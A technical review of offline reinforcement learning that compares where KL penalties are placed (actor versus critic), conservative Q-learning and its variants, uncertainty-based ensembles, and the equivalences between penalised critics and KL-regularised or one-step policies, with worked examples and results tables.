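Jaques and colleagues used a KL value penalty to train their dialogue system in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), before anyone had compared penalizing the value estimate with penalizing the policy. Their reference policy was a pretrained language model. Human evaluators rated the KL-controlled models significantly higher than models trained with the other offline Q-learning methods. That result favours having a KL term, but it doesn't show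 where the term should go.

Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of including the KL term in the value estimate, using four simulated robots from the MuJoCo benchmark (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each robot, they partly trained a SAC policy and used it to collect five datasets. One came from that policy alone, and each of the other four was 40% transitions from the policy, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from purely random actions. For every variant, they searched six actor learning rates and five penalty strengths α (0.1 to 10 for KL) and kept the combination with the best average over the five datasets. Searching separately for each variant matters because the same α penalizes more heavily when the penalty also accumulates through the targets.

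The value penalty had a slight advantage in the main comparison, which used maximum mean discrepancy, and also with both estimates of KL and with the Wasserstein distance. But it was slightly more sensitive to its settings, so a user who cannot tune them in a simulator may not get the advantage.

Learned Q-values poorly predicted which run was best, even when they stayed within a reasonable range. In principle, a value penalty makes this worse, because the Q-values then estimate returns minus KL penalties, and runs with different values of α estimate different quantities.

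The evaluation may have made the comparison less clear, because the trained policies sampled ten actions from the actor and executed the one with the highest Q-value. The deployed policy was therefore greedier than the actor whose divergence training had penalised. The Q-value omits the KL term for the current step, so this selection ignored how unusual each action was.

*FOCAL* (2020) retested both placements in offline meta-learning, where one agent learns from datasets for many related tasks and must adapt to new ones. On complex tasks such as Ant, the value penalty usually needed an extremely large coefficient to converge, and the Ant experiment used α = 1,000,000. With this α and γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.01 per state lowers the Q-values by about a million. The critic converged, whereas the Q-values of a method without behaviour regularisation passed 10¹¹. However, the huge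 negative Q-values produced exploding gradients, which often damaged the network that identifies the task, so *FOCAL* stopped training that network on the critic's loss.

With an actor-only penalty on Walker2d and α = 50, the learned Q-values converged to the true discounted return of about 200. The two results fit the arithmetic above, although they come from different robots and FOCAL estimated KL with a discriminator, the less stable of the two estimation methods. A value penalty can leave the ranking of actions sensible while pushing the Q-values far outside the range of real returns.

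### Separate coefficients for actor and critic

BRAC used one α in both places, although nothing forces the two to be equal. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separated them in an algorithm called ReBRAC. The actor's objective is that of TD3+BC, with squared distance in place of KL and a coefficient α₁. The critic's target has its own coefficient, α₂:

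r + γ ( Q_old(s′, a′) − α₂ ( a′ − â′ )² ),

where a′ comes from the actor and â′ is the action that the dataset records in s′. No behaviour model is necessary. ReBRAC also has a deeper network than TD3+BC, layer normalisation in the critic, larger batches on the locomotion tasks, and a discount of 0.999 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only on reaching the end of a maze. Researchers still build on it: *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) changes how the actor's objective is scaled and leaves both penalty coefficients alone.

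Tarasov and colleagues then removed one component at a time. In the table below, Adroit is a set of tasks for a simulated hand, and the last column shows the average over all tasks.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Adroit | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 | 72.2 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 | 71.5 |
| One shared coefficient | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 | 71.6 |
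| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.4 |
| No layer normalisation | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 38.0 |

Removing the critic penalty lowered the average score by 0.7 points, which could easily be noise with four random seeds per task. Scores on individual tasks moved in both directions. Without the penalty, the score on one of the two large mazes fell from 71.5 to 57.0. The score on the other rose from 46.0 to 56.7, but the full version's scores on that maze had a standard deviation of 40 across seeds.

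Removing the actor penalty severely hurt performance because a penalised Q-value includes penalties for later actions but not for the action being evaluated. Without its own penalty, the actor maximises the critic even where the critic is extrapolating. On HalfCheetah, the damage depended on the data. Without the actor penalty, the score was 31.8 on random data, against 29.9 for the full algorithm, and 4.3 on expert data, against 105.6. This pattern would be expected if the missing penalty matters most where the data contain little variety of action. The test is a little unfair to the critic penalty, though, because α₂ kept a value chosen to work alongside an actor penalty.

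The tuned coefficients follow no obvious rule. Across 36 datasets, the critic's coefficient was larger than the actor's on 13, smaller on 15 and equal on 8. It was a hundred times larger on random HalfCheetah data and a hundred times smaller on expert Hopper data. The best critic coefficient was zero on only two datasets. Using separate coefficients made little difference to performance, since the best shared coefficient scored only 0.6 points lower. Some of the spread in the tuned values is probably due to chance differences between seeds.

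A second coefficient also makes the search longer. The expected locomotion score was 62.0 for one setting drawn at random from the tuning grid and 75.6 for the best of ten. Finding the best of ten requires running all ten policies in the environment.

In *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Choi and Hong (2026) found a larger benefit from treating the two roles differently, without subtracting anything from the targets. Their version of TD3+BC trains two actors, each with its own cloning weight. The first acts in the environment, and the second supplies next actions for the critic's targets. The algorithm adjusts the second actor's weight to limit how far each update moves the targets.

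When they held that weight at its starting value of 0.2, the average over fifteen tasks was 75.9, and letting it adapt raised the average to 83.0. Most of the gain came from the mazes, where the average rose from 55.8 to 70.0, while the locomotion average rose only from 89.3 to 91.7. In three of the four tasks whose weights they plotted, the actor that supplied the targets ended up with the tighter constraint.

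Part of the advantage may come from tuning, because Cho and colleagues chose the speed of adaptation for each task based on the full method's scores, then reused those choices for the fixed-weight control. Still, a gain concentrated in long mazes with a single reward at the end is plausible, because errors in the targets can propagate through the most steps there.

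## The case for lowering the Q-values of actions outside the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar and colleagues, directly lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the data, which neither placement of the KL term does. It places no constraint on the policy. The actor still maximises the critic's estimates, but because those actions now have lower estimates, it is less likely to choose them.

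### Building the CQL loss

The loss starts from half the critic's usual squared error, known as the Bellman error. To this Kumar and colleagues add the average Q-value under a chosen action distribution μ:

β E[ Q(s, a) ], with s from D and a from μ(·|s).

Minimising the sum lowers Q-values wherever μ puts probability. The weight β sets the strength. (Kumar and colleagues write it as α, but it is not a KL coefficient.)

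This lowering-only loss also lowers the values of well-recorded actions that μ happens to take. The full CQL loss therefore subtracts the average Q-value of the dataset's own actions, so that minimising it raises those:

L(Q) = β ( E_μ[ Q(s, a) ] − E_D[ Q(s, a) ] ) + ½ E[ ( r + γ Q_old(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )² ].

If the critic is a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of each update exactly. The lowering-only loss gives Q(s, a) = target − β μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s). The full loss gives

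Q(s, a) = target − β ( μ(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 ).

An action that μ takes more often than the data do loses value, and an action that μ takes less often gains some.

Take the state where action A makes up 99% of the data and is worth 10, while action B makes up 1% and is worth 2. The task ends after either action. Suppose the few recorded outcomes of B were lucky and averaged 15, and the policy π plays each action half the time, with μ = π and β = 0.3.

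| | A | B | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| No penalty | 10 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Lowering-only loss | 9.85 | 0 | 4.92 |
| Full loss | 10.15 | 0.3 | 5.22 |

Both losses bring B's estimate back below A's. The full loss keeps the average closer to its true value but slightly overestimates A.

#### Choosing where to push down

The most dangerous overestimates are at the actions the current critic favours. Kumar and colleagues therefore choose the μ that maximises the penalty, with a regulariser that stops μ from collapsing onto a single action. If the regulariser is the entropy of μ, the solution is μ(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)), and the lowering term becomes a log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum. They call this variant CQL(H):

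L(Q) = β E[ log Σ_a′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ] + ½ (Bellman error), with (s, a) from D.

In the example, CQL(H) with β = 1 converges to Q-values of 10.07 for A and 7.7 for B. Raising β to 5 lowers B's value only to 6.5, because μ gives B less weight as its value falls. With β below about 0.1, B's value stays higher than A's.

The sum has no simple form when actions are continuous, so CQL estimates it from sampled actions, and the estimate gets noisier as actions gain dimensions. Another variant uses the KL divergence from the previous policy as the regulariser. It lowers an exponentially weighted average of the Q-values of that policy's actions, and on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom it trained without the sudden swings seen with CQL(H).

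Either variant adds about 20 lines of code to an existing algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives 1 to 10 as the common range for a fixed weight. A Lagrange multiplier can instead adjust the weight according to the gap between Q-values outside and inside the data.

### What the theorems guarantee

For the lowering-only loss, Kumar and colleagues prove a pointwise lower bound: with high probability, the learned Q-value is at or below the true one for every action in every recorded state. The proof assumes that the Q-values are stored in a table rather than computed by a network. It also assumes that every action has some probability under π_b in each recorded state, and that β is large enough to outweigh sampling error. That error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records, so β can be smaller when there is more data. With exact backups, any positive β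 is enough.

The full loss does not bound the Q-values of individual actions, as the value of 10.15 for A shows. When μ equals π, it guarantees only that the average Q-value under π is at or below the policy's true value. In a single state, that average falls by β times the χ² divergence of π from π_b, and backups lower it further by carrying over the reductions in future states. Kumar and colleagues also prove that the raising term must use π_b, because with any other distribution the loss may overestimate the value of some policy.

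The β that this theorem requires is inversely proportional to the χ² divergence, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches π_b, because the penalty shrinks to zero there while some sampling error remains.

The policy keeps changing during training, and CQL(H) lowers the Q-values of actions weighted in proportion to exp(Q) rather than by the actor's probabilities. Another theorem covers this case, ignoring sampling error, if the actor stays close to the distribution proportional to exp(Q). In the example with β = 1, the actor's probability of choosing B must be within 6.5 percentage points of that distribution's. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave the actor a learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the critic's.

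Leaving out sampling error matters. In the example, no β makes the CQL(H) estimate a lower bound for the policy proportional to exp(Q). At β = 1 the estimate is 9.87 and the true value is 9.33, and at β = 5 they are 9.99 and 9.78. A larger β brings the policy closer to the data, so the estimate is lowered less. The estimate still ranks A above B, as the actor's update requires.

#### A wider gap

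For a large enough β, CQL makes the gap between the average Q-value under π_b and the average under μ larger than it would be with the true values, so Kumar and colleagues call the update gap-expanding. The penalty lowers the average under μ but leaves the average under π_b unchanged, because the small gains at common actions exactly offset the large losses at rare ones.

"Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning" compares the estimated Q-values of recorded actions in Hopper with the highest estimate among several random actions. Under BEAR, which constrains only the policy, the best random action had a higher estimate than the recorded ones. On expert data this gap kept growing, and the policy eventually deteriorated. The gap was smaller on the more varied data from a half-trained policy. Under CQL, the recorded actions generally had higher estimates on both datasets, and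 the policy did not deteriorate in this way.

#### Measured bounds

Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear critics, and to neural networks under an approximation that treats the network as linear around its current weights. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks open, so whether the bound holds for them has to be checked by experiment. The table gives the predicted value of the learned policy minus its actual return on three Hopper datasets. A negative number means the prediction is below the actual return, as a lower bound should be.

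| Method | Medium-expert data | Mixed data | Medium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL(H) | −43.2 | −10.9 | −7.5 |
| Lowering-only CQL | −151.4 | −22.9 | −156.7 |
| Minimum of 20 critics | 24,050 | 2,470 | 885,000 |
| BEAR | 65.9 | 1,399.5 | 4.3 |

CQL(H)'s estimates were below the actual return each time and much closer to it than those from the lowering-only loss. But a lower bound is not always the more accurate estimate. On the medium data, BEAR overestimated the return by 4.3, while CQL(H) underestimated it by 7.5.

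### Why supporters work on the critic

Kostrikov, Tompson and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Fisher Divergence Critic Regularization*, argue that a critic's extrapolated values can overwhelm any penalty on the actor. They illustrate this with a single decision whose action is a number between −1 and 1. The data cover only actions from −0.25 to 0.25, and the reward there rises with distance from zero, so the best recorded actions are at the ends of that range. With a KL penalty on the actor, a large coefficient put the optimum near zero, and a small one put it far outside the recorded range. They found it hard to choose a coefficient that avoided both errors.

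Lowering the critic's estimate also keeps most of the overestimate from spreading to earlier states through backups. With CQL(H) at β = 1, an actor that picks the highest-valued action in s′ chooses A, and the target for a transition into s′ becomes r + 0.99 × 10.07, or r + 9.97. The correct target is r + 9.9, and the target without the penalty was r + 14.85.

Unlike a sampled KL penalty, CQL has the practical advantage of needing no model of the behaviour policy. The term that raises Q-values uses recorded actions, and the term that lowers them uses actions the algorithm can sample itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that π_b is especially hard to estimate when several people or programs contributed data. However, CQL requires extra computation because it has to evaluate the critic at many sampled actions to estimate the log-sum-exp.

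Kostrikov and colleagues show that the raising term also acts as a reward bonus, because subtracting βQ(s, a) from half the squared error has the same gradient as adding β to the reward. In tasks that end when a robot falls, the final state's target stays at zero, so the extra reward favors staying upright. To make the comparison with CQL fair, they added a bonus of 5 to their own method's rewards. Some of CQL's success on such tasks may come from the bonus its raising term provides rather than from pessimism.

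### A critic that contains the behaviour density

Fisher-BRC, the method of Kostrikov and colleagues, builds the data distribution into the critic's formula:

Q(s, a) = O(s, a) + log π_b(a|s).

A cloned behaviour model supplies the logarithm, and a network learns the offset O. The logarithm is very low for actions that are unlikely under the model, which lowers the critic's values for those actions even where there is no data. If O depended only on the state, departing from the clone would not improve the actor's objective. If O were unconstrained, it could cancel the logarithm, and the extrapolation problem would return.

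In continuous control, the actor improves by following the slope of the critic with respect to the action. O can therefore mislead the actor only through its own slope. Fisher-BRC penalises the squared size of that slope at actions drawn from the actor:

L(O) = (Bellman error of O + log π_b) + κ E[ ‖∇_a O(s, a)‖² ], with s from D and a from π(·|s).

Fisher-BRC is named after the Fisher divergence, which compares the slopes of two log-densities. Its penalty is the Fisher divergence between π_Q, the policy proportional to exp(Q), and π_b. The normaliser of exp(Q) does not depend on the action, so it disappears when the log-density is differentiated with respect to the action, and the algorithm avoids CQL's computationally intensive sum. Kostrikov and colleagues show that CQL(H) can be read similarly, because its penalty is, up to a constant, β KL(π_b‖π_Q), the forward KL applied to a policy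 that the critic implies.

Fisher-BRC also adds no divergence terms to the critic's targets, so O + log π_b learns to predict ordinary return. But a KL value penalty shifts the Q-values even when the rewards alone would lead the policy to match the data.

In the one-decision example, the Fisher-BRC objective peaked at the two best recorded actions over a range of κ. The choice of κ mattered more on the simulated robots, where most runs collapsed at κ = 0. At κ = 1 the policy stayed close to the data, which helped on expert datasets and hurt on mediocre ones. After 1.4 hours of cloning, a million training steps took 6.2 hours, compared with 16.3 hours for CQL. Unlike CQL, however, Fisher-BRC depends on a behaviour model. If that model assigns high density to an action missing from the data, the error directly affects the Q-value.

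### Lowering values by uncertainty

CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, which is only a proxy for the critic's possible error. If B makes up 1% of a million records of the same state, its 10,000 outcomes are enough to estimate its value accurately. At a fixed β, CQL still lowers B's Q-value by as much as it would if B had one outcome in a hundred records.

A more direct approach estimates the uncertainty and subtracts it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as online exploration in reverse. An online algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain values so that the agent goes and investigates, while pessimistic value iteration subtracts the same kind of term:

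Q(s, a) = (estimated reward) + (estimated value of the next state) − Γ(s, a).

Γ bounds the estimation error and is small where data are plentiful. Subtracting Γ inside the Bellman backup means that uncertainty about a later action also lowers the values of earlier actions that lead to it.

Γ is difficult to compute for a neural network, so methods usually use disagreement among several critics instead. SAC-N trains N critics from different starting points and uses the smallest of their estimates in the target. *UNIQ* (2026) explains that if the estimates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is the mean minus c(N)σ. c(N) grows slowly, from about 1.5 with 10 critics to about 3.0 with 500. *Q-Ensemble for Offline RL* (2022) reports that SAC-N needed up to 500 critics on some datasets.

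That slow growth helps explain why 20 critics overestimated so badly in Kumar and colleagues' measurements. An ensemble protects the actor only where its members disagree, and networks with the same design and data can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. EDAC, a refinement of SAC-N, adds a term that encourages the critics to differ. According to *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this improved the uncertainty estimates and made the policies more reliable. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) reports that EDAC needed up to 90% fewer critics than the plain ensemble. Neither algorithm needs a behaviour model or has to sample unrecorded actions to lower those actions' Q-values.

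*UNIQ* objects that adding critics increases pessimism at every state and action, because c(N) multiplies σ at all of them. Its critics estimate different levels of the return distribution, and it uses the computation this saves to calibrate the penalty.

### The objection from excessive pessimism

Like a KL penalty, CQL penalizes rare actions whether they are mistakes or successes. At β = 1, CQL(H) would value B at 7.7 even if B were worth 15. If the data never contain an action, no term in the loss stops the penalty from lowering its Q-value. In a tabular Q-function, that value would keep falling for as long as training continued, which is one reason the theorems assume that every action has some data.

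The reductions also accumulate over future steps, as they do with a KL value penalty. Q-values that are all too low by the same amount still rank actions correctly, but they can do a lot of harm once the agent starts collecting new data.

#### Unlearning at the start of online training

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that CQL's performance on a simulated pick-and-place task fell as soon as online training began, then recovered while the Q-values rose to a realistic scale. To see why, suppose the offline policy is worth 10 but the critic values it at −5. If the agent tries a poor action worth 2, the critic, now trained on a real outcome, values that action above those of the offline policy, and the actor switches to the worse action.

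Their remedy, Cal-QL, stops pushing once a value is low enough. It replaces Q in the lowering term with the larger of Q and a reference value:

β ( E_π[ max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ) ] − E_D[ Q(s, a) ] ).

Cal-QL estimates V_ref, the value of the behaviour policy, from the rewards that followed each recorded state, so the estimate requires no extrapolation. When Q falls below V_ref, the maximum of Q and V_ref no longer depends on Q, and the penalty stops lowering Q. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if the policy's average Q-value is at least V_ref in every recorded state.

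Regret during online training, the return lost relative to an optimal policy, has two parts. Calibration limits the first, which is the optimal value minus the critic's highest Q-value. Conservatism limits the second, which is that highest Q-value minus the policy's true value.

Across 11 tasks, Cal-QL's average score rose from 44 after offline training to 90 after online training, while CQL's rose from 42 to 71. The nearly equal starting points suggest that the excess pessimism did little damage offline. Keeping CQL's penalty during online training was better than dropping it, since a run that switched from CQL to plain SAC when online training began fell from 42 to 29.

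How much Cal-QL improves on CQL depends on the data. On a maze dataset with diverse routes, CQL's values were already above V_ref almost everywhere, and the two methods performed similarly. On a narrow dataset, where every scripted route had the same start and goal, CQL's performance dropped when online training began and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop.

#### Milder penalties

In *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Chen (2025) change the critic's target instead of adding a CQL term. They move it partway towards the critic's current value for the policy's action, and subtract a penalty on the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. They treat a target above the critic's value for the policy's action as a sign of overestimation, but the target is for the recorded action, which may be better than the policy's.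 The correction would then shrink a real advantage, unless the cloning penalty has already brought the two actions close together. They also prove that a stronger constraint widens the gap between learned and true Q-values, so their method too depends on a well-chosen weight.

Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the need for a penalty by relying less on unrecorded actions. Their algorithm, CPQL, keeps the CQL loss but computes the target over several recorded steps:

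target_i = r_i + γ [ (1 − λ) Q_old(s_{i+1}, a′) + λ target_{i+1} ].

Here a′ comes from the actor, while target_{i+1} continues along the recorded trajectory. If the actor picks B, whose Q-value is inflated to 15, and the recorded continuation is worth 10, λ = 0.5 gives a next-state value of 12.5 and halves the overestimate. This leaves less overestimation for β to cancel, so a smaller β is enough. Without the CQL term, repeated updates converge to the value of a mixture that follows π_b with probability λ and π otherwise.

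Kim and Oh varied β from 0.1 to 5 on the Walker2d robot. CQL's scores changed sharply with β, while CPQL's were higher and steadier. When online training followed, CQL's scores dropped at first, and the drop was larger at higher β. CPQL largely avoided the drop and then improved faster than Cal-QL.

Kim and Oh prove that the mixture performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, provided β is large enough to cover sampling error. The guarantee applies only to the mixture, but the actor CPQL trains is π alone. The method is also weaker on poor data, because the recorded continuations pull the values towards those of bad behaviour. Kim and Oh acknowledge that single-step targets can be preferable in that case, and setting λ to zero restores them.

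#### Never querying an unseen action

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further and removes the actor from the critic's targets. It fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions and uses r + γV(s′) as the target. An ordinary average of those Q-values would only reproduce the value of the behaviour policy, so IQL weights errors by τ for actions whose Q-values are above V(s) and by 1 − τ for those below. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the Q-value of the best recorded action. In the running example, where B's few records average 15, V is 10.05 at τ = 0.5 and 10.42 at τ = 0.9.

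IQL then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted behaviour cloning, as AWR and AWAC do. It never evaluates actions outside the data, so it doesn't need to lower inflated values for them. IQL can still give too much weight to lucky outcomes when τ is close to 1, and it cannot learn that an action outside the data is better than those in it.

#### Doing without conservatism

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) question whether pessimism is the right response to missing data. In their simplest case, an agent chooses between two arms 100 times. The dataset covers only one arm, which pays off half the time. With a large enough penalty on uncertainty, the agent always pulls that arm, even if the unknown arm is much better. They instead train an agent on many plausible models of the environment, so that it learns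 to adapt to whichever one it meets. This agent tries the unknown arm briefly, then keeps pulling the better of the two. It loses a little reward when the unknown arm is worse and gains much more when that arm is considerably better.

The larger version, NEUBAY, learns an ensemble of environment models and plans through them for 64 to 512 steps. These long plans limit overestimation in place of a penalty. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate is discounted to less than 8% of its size after 256 steps, and the rest of the target value comes from predicted rewards. Versions with short plans failed because they severely overestimated values. Over 33 datasets, NEUBAY was on par with the leading conservative methods and set new best results on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where staying close to the data helps least.

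The argument assumes that the agent can experiment after deployment and recover from its mistakes. If the agent must act well on the first attempt, as when choosing a patient's treatment, trying the unknown arm may be the risk that offline training was meant to avoid.

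## When the two kinds of penalty produce the same policy

Some of the difference between the two approaches is only notation. Lowering Q-values can be the same calculation as penalising the policy's KL divergence from a suitably chosen reference. Under stricter conditions, a penalised critic also produces the same policy as a KL penalty on the actor.

### Every penalty on Q-values has a matching reference policy

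Suppose an algorithm subtracts a penalty p(s, a) from each Q-value and, as SAC does, adds a bonus αH(π) for the policy's entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The penalty defines a policy that gives less probability to actions with larger penalties:

π_p(a|s) = exp( −p(s, a)/α ) / Σ exp( −p(s, a′)/α ), summed over all actions a′.

Let c(s) be α times the logarithm of the denominator. Then α log π_p(a|s) = −p(s, a) − c(s), and putting this into the KL penalty gives

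E[ Q(s, a) ] − α KL(π‖π_p) = E[ Q(s, a) − p(s, a) ] + αH(π) − c(s).

*Know Your Boundaries* proves its equivalence theorem using this rearrangement with α = 1. The policy does not affect c(s), so for a given critic the same policy maximises both sides. If the KL term also enters the critic's targets, the two training procedures still match, provided the targets on the right-hand side keep c(s′).

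CQL and BRAC with KL fit the same formula with very different reference policies π_p. For BRAC with KL, the penalty is −α log π_b(a|s), and π_p is the behaviour policy π_b. *Know Your Boundaries* lists CQL's penalty as β(μ/π_b − 1), which is the amount the full CQL loss subtracts from Q-values in the tabular case. In the earlier example, action B makes up 1% of the data, μ chooses it half the time and β is 0.3. With α = 1, CQL's penalty then matches a KL penalty towards a policy that takes B about once in 2.8 million decisions. This reference also changes during training, because μ changes with the critic or the actor.

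*Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) argues that CQL's theoretical results carry over to KL-regularised Q-learning if the amount subtracted from each state's value uses the KL divergence instead of E[π/π_b − 1]. For a lower bound on the true return, α would still have to be large enough to outweigh the critic's errors.

#### The state-dependent term

Dropping c(s′) from the critic's targets can change the policy. *Know Your Boundaries* allows it when c is nearly equal in all states, since shifting every Q-value by the same constant leaves the policy unchanged. But small differences in c add up over future steps. If c varies by up to ε between states, dropping it can change the gap between two Q-values by up to γε/(1 − γ), or 99ε at γ = 0.99. BRAC avoids this problem because the probabilities under π_b sum to one, which makes c(s) zero in every state.

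For other penalties, the term c can reverse a decision. Suppose α = 1 and route L leads to a state where both available actions have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 3. Route R leads to a state where both actions have a reward of 1 and no penalty. The penalties are equal within each state, so π_p is uniform and the KL penalty is zero. With the KL penalty, L therefore has a value of 2 and R has a value of 1. Subtracting the penalty directly, without c, gives −0.31 for L and 1.69 for R, including the entropy bonus. The preferred route changes because the direct penalty lowers the value of a state where every action is unfamiliar, whereas the KL penalty depends only on differences between actions within a state.

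Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) derived an earlier form of the equivalence in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*. They showed that as α approaches zero, the KL version subtracts only p(s, a) minus the smallest penalty available in that state. In this limit, the two versions agree if every state has an action with no penalty. This assumption is reasonable for recorded states, where at least one action is in the data, but not for states outside the dataset.

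With a table of Q-values for every state and action, and exact updates, subtracting the penalty from the reward produces the same sequence of policies as subtracting it from the next state's Q-values. This equivalence does not carry over to offline training in practice. The rewards there belong to recorded actions, whose penalties are close to zero, so subtracting the penalty from the reward has almost no effect. Subtracting it from the next state's Q-values lowers the values of the unrecorded actions that the actor proposes.

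#### Two other translations

When the policy is proportional to exp(Q), the CQL(H) penalty can be read as a forward KL, which makes it a behaviour-cloning loss. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to give CQL and TD3+BC the same kind of learned coefficient, which rises in states where the policy gives recorded actions too little probability. The link requires the actor to match exp(Q), but CQL trains its actor separately, so the match is only approximate.

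*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) derives the link from constrained optimisation. The objective is to maximise reward minus a divergence between the state-action pairs that the policy visits and those in the data. The visits must be consistent with the environment's transitions, and the Q-values are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this. The paper derives CQL as one version of the resulting problem. The divergence covers states as well as actions, so it penalises a policy for reaching unfamiliar states even if the policy acts there as the behaviour policy would.

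### One-step reinforcement learning

The second equivalence involves a method that stops after one improvement. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, first fit Q_b, the Q-values of the behaviour policy. The next action in each target comes from π_b, so the targets need no values for unfamiliar actions. They then train the actor once to maximise

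E[ Q_b(s, a) ] − α E[ KL(π(·|s)‖π_b(·|s)) ], with s from D and a from π(·|s),

and never re-estimate the critic for the new policy. The actor can still exploit errors in Q_b, but those errors cannot feed back into the targets.

They compared this one-step version with two others that used the same KL penalty. The multi-step version repeats the full cycle several times, training to convergence each time, and the iterative version alternates single gradient steps like an ordinary actor-critic. They tried six values of α for each version. The table averages each version's D4RL scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper.

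| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 74.8 | 56.6 | 59.0 |
| Medium-expert | 102.2 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| Random | 6.9 | 11.4 | 10.4 |

Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute the losses from repetition to two causes. First, as the policy moves away from π_b, less of the data is relevant to evaluating it. Second, the algorithm reuses the same data each round, so the critic's errors persist and each new policy exploits them more. To separate the causes, they trained fresh critics on held-out data. These critics' squared error still grew as the policy moved away from π_b, but they did not show the same bias towards overestimation.

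Repetition helped on random data, where coverage is wide and the behaviour policy's own values provide little information about good behaviour. But when random and medium HalfCheetah data were mixed, a small share of medium data was enough for the one-step version to perform better.

Under an exact KL penalty, repeating the actor's update with the same critic is equivalent to using a smaller α. The first update multiplies π_b by exp(Q/α), and a second, with the KL penalty measured from the resulting policy, multiplies by exp(Q/α) again, so two updates at α equal one at α/2. The benefit of further steps therefore has to come from re-estimating the critic.

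### A penalised critic that learns the behaviour policy's values

Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a critic penalty that gives exactly the one-step policy. Their critic resembles a classifier. It assumes positive Q-values, converts each one to the fraction Q/(Q + 1), and fits that fraction to the converted target with a cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for predicting probabilities. As in CQL, a penalty lowers values at the policy's actions and raises them at recorded ones, but it acts on log(Q + 1):

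E_π[ log(Q + 1) ] − E_D[ log(Q + 1) ].

At a coefficient of exactly 1, the second term cancels a matching term in the cross-entropy loss. If y(s, a) is the usual target, r + γ E[Q_old(s′, a′)] with a′ from π, the remaining loss for each action is smallest at

Q(s, a) = y(s, a) π_b(a|s)/π(a|s).

The ratio multiplies the target, whereas CQL's penalty subtracts from it. At the next backup, the average over π contains π(a′|s′) × π_b(a′|s′)/π(a′|s′), and π cancels. Each target therefore averages over the behaviour policy's actions, although the algorithm sampled them from π. Repeated updates converge to

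Q(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) π_b(a|s)/π(a|s).

The actor in this method maximises the average logarithm of Q, which is now

E[ log Q_b(s, a) ] − KL(π‖π_b).

This is the one-step objective with α = 1 and log Q_b in place of Q_b. Its maximiser is proportional to π_b(a|s) Q_b(s, a). If action A makes up 99% of the data and is worth 10, and action B makes up the rest and is estimated at 15, the policy takes B 1.5% of the time. With Q_b itself in the objective, the KL penalty would need an α of about 12 to keep B at 1.5%, so a coefficient of 1 is a strong penalty when the objective uses log Q_b.

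At this solution, the penalised critic assigns both actions a value of 10.05. If one action had a higher value, the actor would shift towards it, and the critic would then lower that action's value. Eysenbach and colleagues found that alternating between actor and critic updates did not converge, so they instead updated the critic with a moving average of past policies.

The proof needs all of the following:

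- a finite table of states and actions, with exact targets and no sampling error
- positive rewards
- a critic that has converged
- the cross-entropy loss and the logarithmic penalty, with a coefficient of 1
- a policy that takes only actions that π_b also takes

Adding a constant to make every reward positive doesn't change the best unpenalised policy, but it does change the penalised one. If the constant raises the rewards for A and B to 100 and 105, the penalised policy takes B only 1.05% of the time. The two methods still produce the same policy, but it is now closer to the data.

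An extension covers other coefficients by replacing π in the penalty with a mixture of π and π_b. It also draws the next actions in the targets from that mixture, so the critic still learns Q_b for every coefficient. The extension doesn't apply to ordinary CQL with a small β, because the targets there use only the current policy.

### How closely the algorithms agree in tests

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested the construction in a 5×5 grid with five actions per cell. In three versions of the task, the two methods produced nearly identical action probabilities (R² ≥ 0.999). In one version, both learned the same poor policy because they relied on the behaviour policy's values. In another, the data contained a single ten-step path to the goal. Both penalised methods followed that path, while an unpenalised critic overestimated the values of untried actions. These results confirm the algebra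 and show that the procedure can converge.

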